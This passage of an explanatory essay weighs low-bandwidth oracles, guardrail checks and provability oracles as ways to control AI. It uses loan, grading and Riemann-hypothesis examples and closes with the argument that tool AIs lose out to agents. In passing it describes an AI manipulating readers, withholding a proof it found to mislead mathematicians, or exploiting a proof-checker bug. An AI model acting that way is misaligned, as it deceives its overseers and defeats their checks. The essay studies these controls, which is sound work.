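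With Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle, the designers approve every possible answer in advance. A guardrail has only two possible outcomes, but its "yes" releases whatever the other AI has proposed, which could be a long program that nobody has read. Its safety therefore depends much more on the predictor's accuracy than on the small number of possible answers.

The guardrail can also apply to the predictor's own answers. In the 2026 version, it compares the odds of harm if the system publishes a probability with the odds if it publishes nothing. If publishing would raise the odds too much, the system returns "noprediction" instead. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the safer choice, and note that situations where silence is risky need separate analysis. For example, silence could be harmful if a doctor is waiting for a warning about a dangerous drug.

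Many small risks can also add up. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by less than 5%, and the chance of disaster starts at one in 10,000. If 100 answers each raised the odds by just under 5% and their effects multiplied, the chance would rise to about 1.3%, even though the guardrail applied its rule correctly each time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a total risk budget that the system would divide among its answers. They leave the details to future work, as well as whether several predictors would remain safe when they interact.

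*AI Safety* recommends adding other controls that are at least partly independent of the predictor. If a second check missed the same harms as the first, its "yes" would increase confidence but provide little extra protection.

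## What coarse answers cost in usefulness

Restricting an AI to a short list of answers may prevent it from manipulating people, but also from doing most of what they want. Coarse output loses information, makes some tasks impossible, and omits the reasoning people would need to check an answer. Systems restricted to it also have to compete with less restricted ones. The loss of information can be small. In a simple model of a loan decision, a well-chosen three-colour signal works as well as an exact score. The other problems are harder to avoid, except for a few questions, such as whether a theorem has a proof, where a separate program can check the AI's work.

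### How much a loan officer loses

Suppose an AI gives calibrated repayment scores, spread evenly from 0% to 100%, to a loan officer who reasons perfectly. Wrong approvals and wrong refusals are equally bad. Each applicant's employer also provides a reference, which points to the right decision two times in three. If the reference and the score are related only through their link to repayment, the officer should let the reference decide only when the score is between 33% and 67%. Outside that range, the score is stronger evidence than the reference.

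The table shows how often the officer decides correctly. The last column assumes better references, which are right 80% of the time.

| What the officer sees besides the reference | References right 67% of the time | References right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Yes or no, threshold 50% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Three colours, divided at 33% and 67% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Exact score | 77.8% | 84.0% |

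With the weaker references, the three colours lose no usefulness, because the officer can follow the AI on red and green and the reference on amber. The three-level signal in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment also lost almost no usefulness.

The yes-or-no answer lowers the officer's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The officer follows the AI every time, even when it is close to guessing, so the AI has too much influence in those cases. The whole loss comes from applicants with scores between 33% and 67%, for whom accuracy drops from 67% to 58%. Applicants at 5% or 95% would get the same decision whatever their employer wrote, so the officer doesn't need their exact scores.

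With the better references, the yes-or-no answer has no influence on the officer's decisions. A "yes" means a 75% chance of repayment on average, but a bad reference lowers that to 43%, so the officer follows the reference every time and makes more mistakes than with the exact score. The three colours also become less useful, because amber should now cover scores from 20% to 80%. The bands have to suit the user's own evidence, which the designer often doesn't know.

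### Measuring the loss without a decision

Izumo (2025), in *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions*, proposes a measure that does not depend on what anyone will do with the answer. It compares the real distribution of scores with the best guess of someone who knows only how many people are in each category. That person has no reason to think any score within a category is more common than another, so they spread each category's share evenly over its scores. If *P*(*u*) is the real share of people with score *u*, and *Q*(*u*) is the guessed share, then

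$$\text{information loss} = \sum_u P(u)\,\ln\frac{P(u)}{Q(u)}.$$

Izumo's example is a class of ten students who score 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 10 on a test marked out of 10. If the pass mark is 5, six students fail. Spreading this 60% of the class evenly over the five failing scores (0 to 4) gives 12% for each, although 30% of the class scored 3 and nobody scored 1. Spreading the other 40% evenly over the six passing scores (5 to 10) gives about 6.7% for each. The total loss is 0.521.

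| Pass mark | Students who pass | Information loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a single category) | 10 | 0.564 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.521 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.421 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.381 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.563 |

Izumo proves that the loss is zero only if every score within each category is equally common, which rarely happens. A pass mark of 7 loses the least information in this class, but Izumo does not recommend it for every purpose. For example, if 6 points are enough to keep up with the next course, the pass mark should be 6.

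The measure can be a poor guide to usefulness in other ways. Pass marks of 7 and 10 pass the same student, yet one loses much more information than the other. In the loan example, scores are spread evenly, so the measured loss is zero for any set of bands, and even for a program that never answered, although the officer does better with the exact score. The measure shows how well someone could reconstruct the overall spread of scores. That may matter to a school that publishes its results, but a loan officer needs to know about one applicant.

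An 11-point scale can be split into consecutive bands in 1,024 ways, so designers need a way to choose. Izumo suggests picking the split that minimises the sum of the information lost and a penalty for complexity, such as the number of bands. Without the penalty, the best choice would always be the exact score, because it loses no information. Designers still have to set the size of the penalty by deciding how much simplicity is worth to the user.

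### Tasks that need too many answers

Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one of 1,000 options, because each answer can halve the options that remain, and ten halvings can reduce 1,024 options to one. But someone has to list the options first, and every answer has to be right. If each answer is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

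Writing takes far more answers. The table gives rough figures.

| Task | Yes-or-no answers needed |
|---|---|
| Choose one of 1,000 options | 10 |
| Write 500 words, with ten plausible choices for each word | About 1,700 |
| Spell out the same page as 3,000 characters, from a set of 32 | 15,000 |
| Spell out 50 lines of code as 2,000 characters, from a set of 95 | About 13,100 |

At ten seconds per answer, spelling out the page would take almost 42 hours. It would also remove the protection that coarse output is meant to provide, because a series of answers that long could also spell out a manipulative page.

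Restricting AI systems to coarse answers rules out much of what people use AI for in 2026, including writing, programming and long tasks that agents carry out by themselves. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) said in September that people no longer need to write code in Python or in Lean, a language for checking proofs, because AI can generate it. An agent that fixes a program has to read files, run commands and write new code, and a short list could not cover all the commands it might need. Coarse output can still help with such work, for example as a yes-or-no check on each action the agent proposes.

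### The search for useful oracle questions

In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle, to find out what restricted systems could still do. People could submit questions for a low-bandwidth oracle or for a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Armstrong accepted that safety made the oracles less useful, because users could not ask whatever they liked or hold a long discussion to clarify terms. In a later reminder, Armstrong added that every question had to include an automated way of checking the answer.

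Some entrants submitted open questions, such as which global risk people were neglecting. A low-bandwidth oracle cannot answer these unless someone first lists the possible answers.

Armstrong announced the winners almost a year later, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Wei Dai and a user called William_S shared the prize for the low-bandwidth oracle. Wei Dai suggested using it to predict crime, and William_S suggested having it critique plans.

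An oracle can make predictions or critique plans in short answers, but both uses have limits. Suppose the police ask which of 50 districts will have the most burglaries next week, and then send extra patrols to the district the oracle names. If the patrols deter burglars, the prediction may turn out wrong and the oracle may lose its reward for a useful warning. If the patrols lead the police to record more crime there, the prediction could come true because the oracle made it. An oracle that critiques plans could identify the weakest of 20 steps for the planners to examine, but it could not explain what was wrong or describe a better plan.

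Wei Dai also won the prize for the counterfactual oracle, for ideas about having it predict work that people would otherwise do themselves. One was to ask which posts would be most popular on an AI safety forum in some future period if nobody saw the oracle's answer. Researchers could then read their own future work early. This could be much more useful than the name of a district, but it needs long answers, so it depends entirely on the oracle having no motive to manipulate its readers.

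A user called cousin_it won $150 for pointing out a flaw in using such oracles repeatedly. An oracle might predict a message that someone will write next week, when that person has already read another oracle's prediction about the week after. A chain of these predictions could reach a future in which a dangerous AI exists, and that AI could write the message that people read today. One proposed fix is to stop using oracles for a time whenever an answer goes unread, which breaks the chain but leaves people without an oracle during the pause.

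### Answers without reasons

A bare "no" gives a rejected loan applicant nothing to dispute. If the program gave two missed payments as the reason, the applicant could show that the payments belonged to someone else with the same name. Experiments have found that explanations often fail to help people catch errors while they are making a decision, but an applicant who knows the facts, or an auditor with time to look them up, is better able to spot them.

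An auditor can still compare many of a program's coarse answers with what happened later. This comparison can show that the program is often wrong, but not why, or which of its current answers are mistaken. In lending, it also works badly for refusals, because the bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

### A "yes" that needs no trust

Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check a proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, written mainly by Yudkowsky, explores this idea in a conversation between Alice, who thinks question-answering AIs are safe, and Bob, who keeps finding dangers. They end up with the oracle mentioned earlier, which Bob agrees might be safe. It shows only whether a separate program has accepted the AI's proof (1) or not (0). People choose in advance which statements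 are to be proved, and the program checks the proofs against the standard axioms of set theory.

If the checking program works, a 1 means that a valid proof exists, whatever the AI's aims. But a 0 means only that the AI did not provide one, so a self-serving AI could still mislead mathematicians by withholding a proof it had found.

Bob complains that the system is now useless. Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, but Bob wants to prevent a disaster caused by AI. He says that researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's AI safety institute, almost never know exactly which theorem they want to prove, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems. He estimates that the oracle would have advanced their field by a week or a month. An oracle that could suggest theorems would help more, but it would also have many more ways to influence people.

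In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic. There was no paper, only code in Lean (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Such code contains a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

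People did not have to read the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis to know that it was correct. Eight days before its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had explained which tests AI-written Lean code needs to pass. Torres (2026) summarises them as four questions in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four within about a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

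| Question | How the communities answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the Riemann hypothesis? | It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement and not another? | Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical |
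| Could it exploit a bug in Lean? | Several independent programs checked the proof, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one |

One of the independent programs checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

The last question matters most if the AI might be dishonest. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that the number of bugs found in Lean and other proof checkers spiked briefly in 2026, partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, had not seen an agent try this without being asked.

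The third question is easier to overlook. In a post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard notes that OpenAI had released Lean code with 290 of its theorems, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did. Someone told only that "the code passed" could still have drawn the wrong conclusion, so a trustworthy "yes" has to come with the exact statement the computer checked.

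Few other questions allow this kind of check. No program can currently prove that a borrower will repay or that a patient has eczema, so a "yes" to either question is only as reliable as the system that gives it.

### What mathematicians lose without the proof

A verified "yes" to the Riemann hypothesis would be valuable by itself, because mathematicians have proved many results by assuming the hypothesis is true, and a "yes" would confirm them all. But it would not give anyone the ideas behind the proof.

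The Lean code has left mathematicians in a similar position so far. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, then said that this was a joke and that it was 60,000. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying that mathematicians "don't even know why the theorem is true".

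Tao (2026) described this problem three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He argues that solving a problem and verifying the solution are only the first two of five stages. Someone then has to explain the proof clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it into their own work, and the result has to become part of the standard theory that students learn. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, partly because many applications become possible only then.

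An oracle that withheld the proof would stop this process after the second stage. An answer of 1 would give mathematicians nothing to study, whereas they can search the 17 million lines of code for ideas, although Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting them to take years. Later AI systems could suffer too, because today's systems, as Tao points out, learned from theories that mathematicians had already organised and explained.

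De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that something counts as a proof only if people can share it, understand it and gain insight from it. Their objection is about the purpose of proofs and does not cast doubt on the theorem. By this standard, a provability oracle would never give mathematicians a proof.

Longer answers do not guarantee understanding either. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often explains trivial steps at length and the most original ones only briefly. The writing can also be so smooth that readers cannot tell which parts are difficult.

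### Competition from less restricted systems

Even where a restricted system is useful, people may prefer one that can do more. Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that AIs that only give information will lose out to agents, which act by themselves.

The first drawback of coarse answers is economic. People who ask for directions want to reach their destination, and an agent could take them there. Human approval also limits speed. If a person accounts for half the time that each decision takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the number of decisions. As AI improves, people may also introduce more mistakes than they correct. Branwen describes this happening in chess tournaments where people played with computer help. At first the players chose most of the moves themselves, but from about 2007, human errors increasingly decided the games.

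Branwen's second reason is that agents will be more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem should learn more from the same resources. Besides, an agent can always choose to just answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best question-answering system.

This last argument resembles Blackwell's proof that a perfect reasoner never gains from a coarser message. Both depend on someone using the extra options well. An agent with its own aims might use them against the user.

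*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says that AI companies are already making their systems more agentic, and that this makes business sense because users want it. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks an AI for the best plan to achieve a goal, the most effective plan may be to let the AI carry it out. A low-bandwidth oracle could not propose this unless that option was on its list of possible answers.

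In the conversation about the provability oracle, Bob argues that a restricted AI may be safe but cannot protect anyone from the more dangerous systems that other people build. He thinks that if a restricted AI is only slightly safer than an agent, it is not worth giving up the agent's abilities.

The main reply is that a restricted system can be good enough, and even preferable, where mistakes are very costly. Suppose an agent that handles loan applications by itself saves a bank €30 more per application than a system that only answers "yes" or "no", but makes one more serious mistake in every 10,000 applications. The restricted system is better if each such mistake costs the bank more than €300,000. A bank that makes small consumer loans would probably choose the agent, while one that finances factories might not.

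Companies can also restrict an agent without confining it to a choice of a few answers. High-frequency trading programs, for example, buy and sell without waiting for human approval, but only within tight limits.

Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. Its strength depends partly on who pays for mistakes. A bank that bears the full €300,000 loss has good reason to keep the restricted system. If borrowers or other banks bear most of the loss, the agent still looks cheaper to the bank, which may keep the restricted system only if the law requires it or makes the bank pay for the harm.
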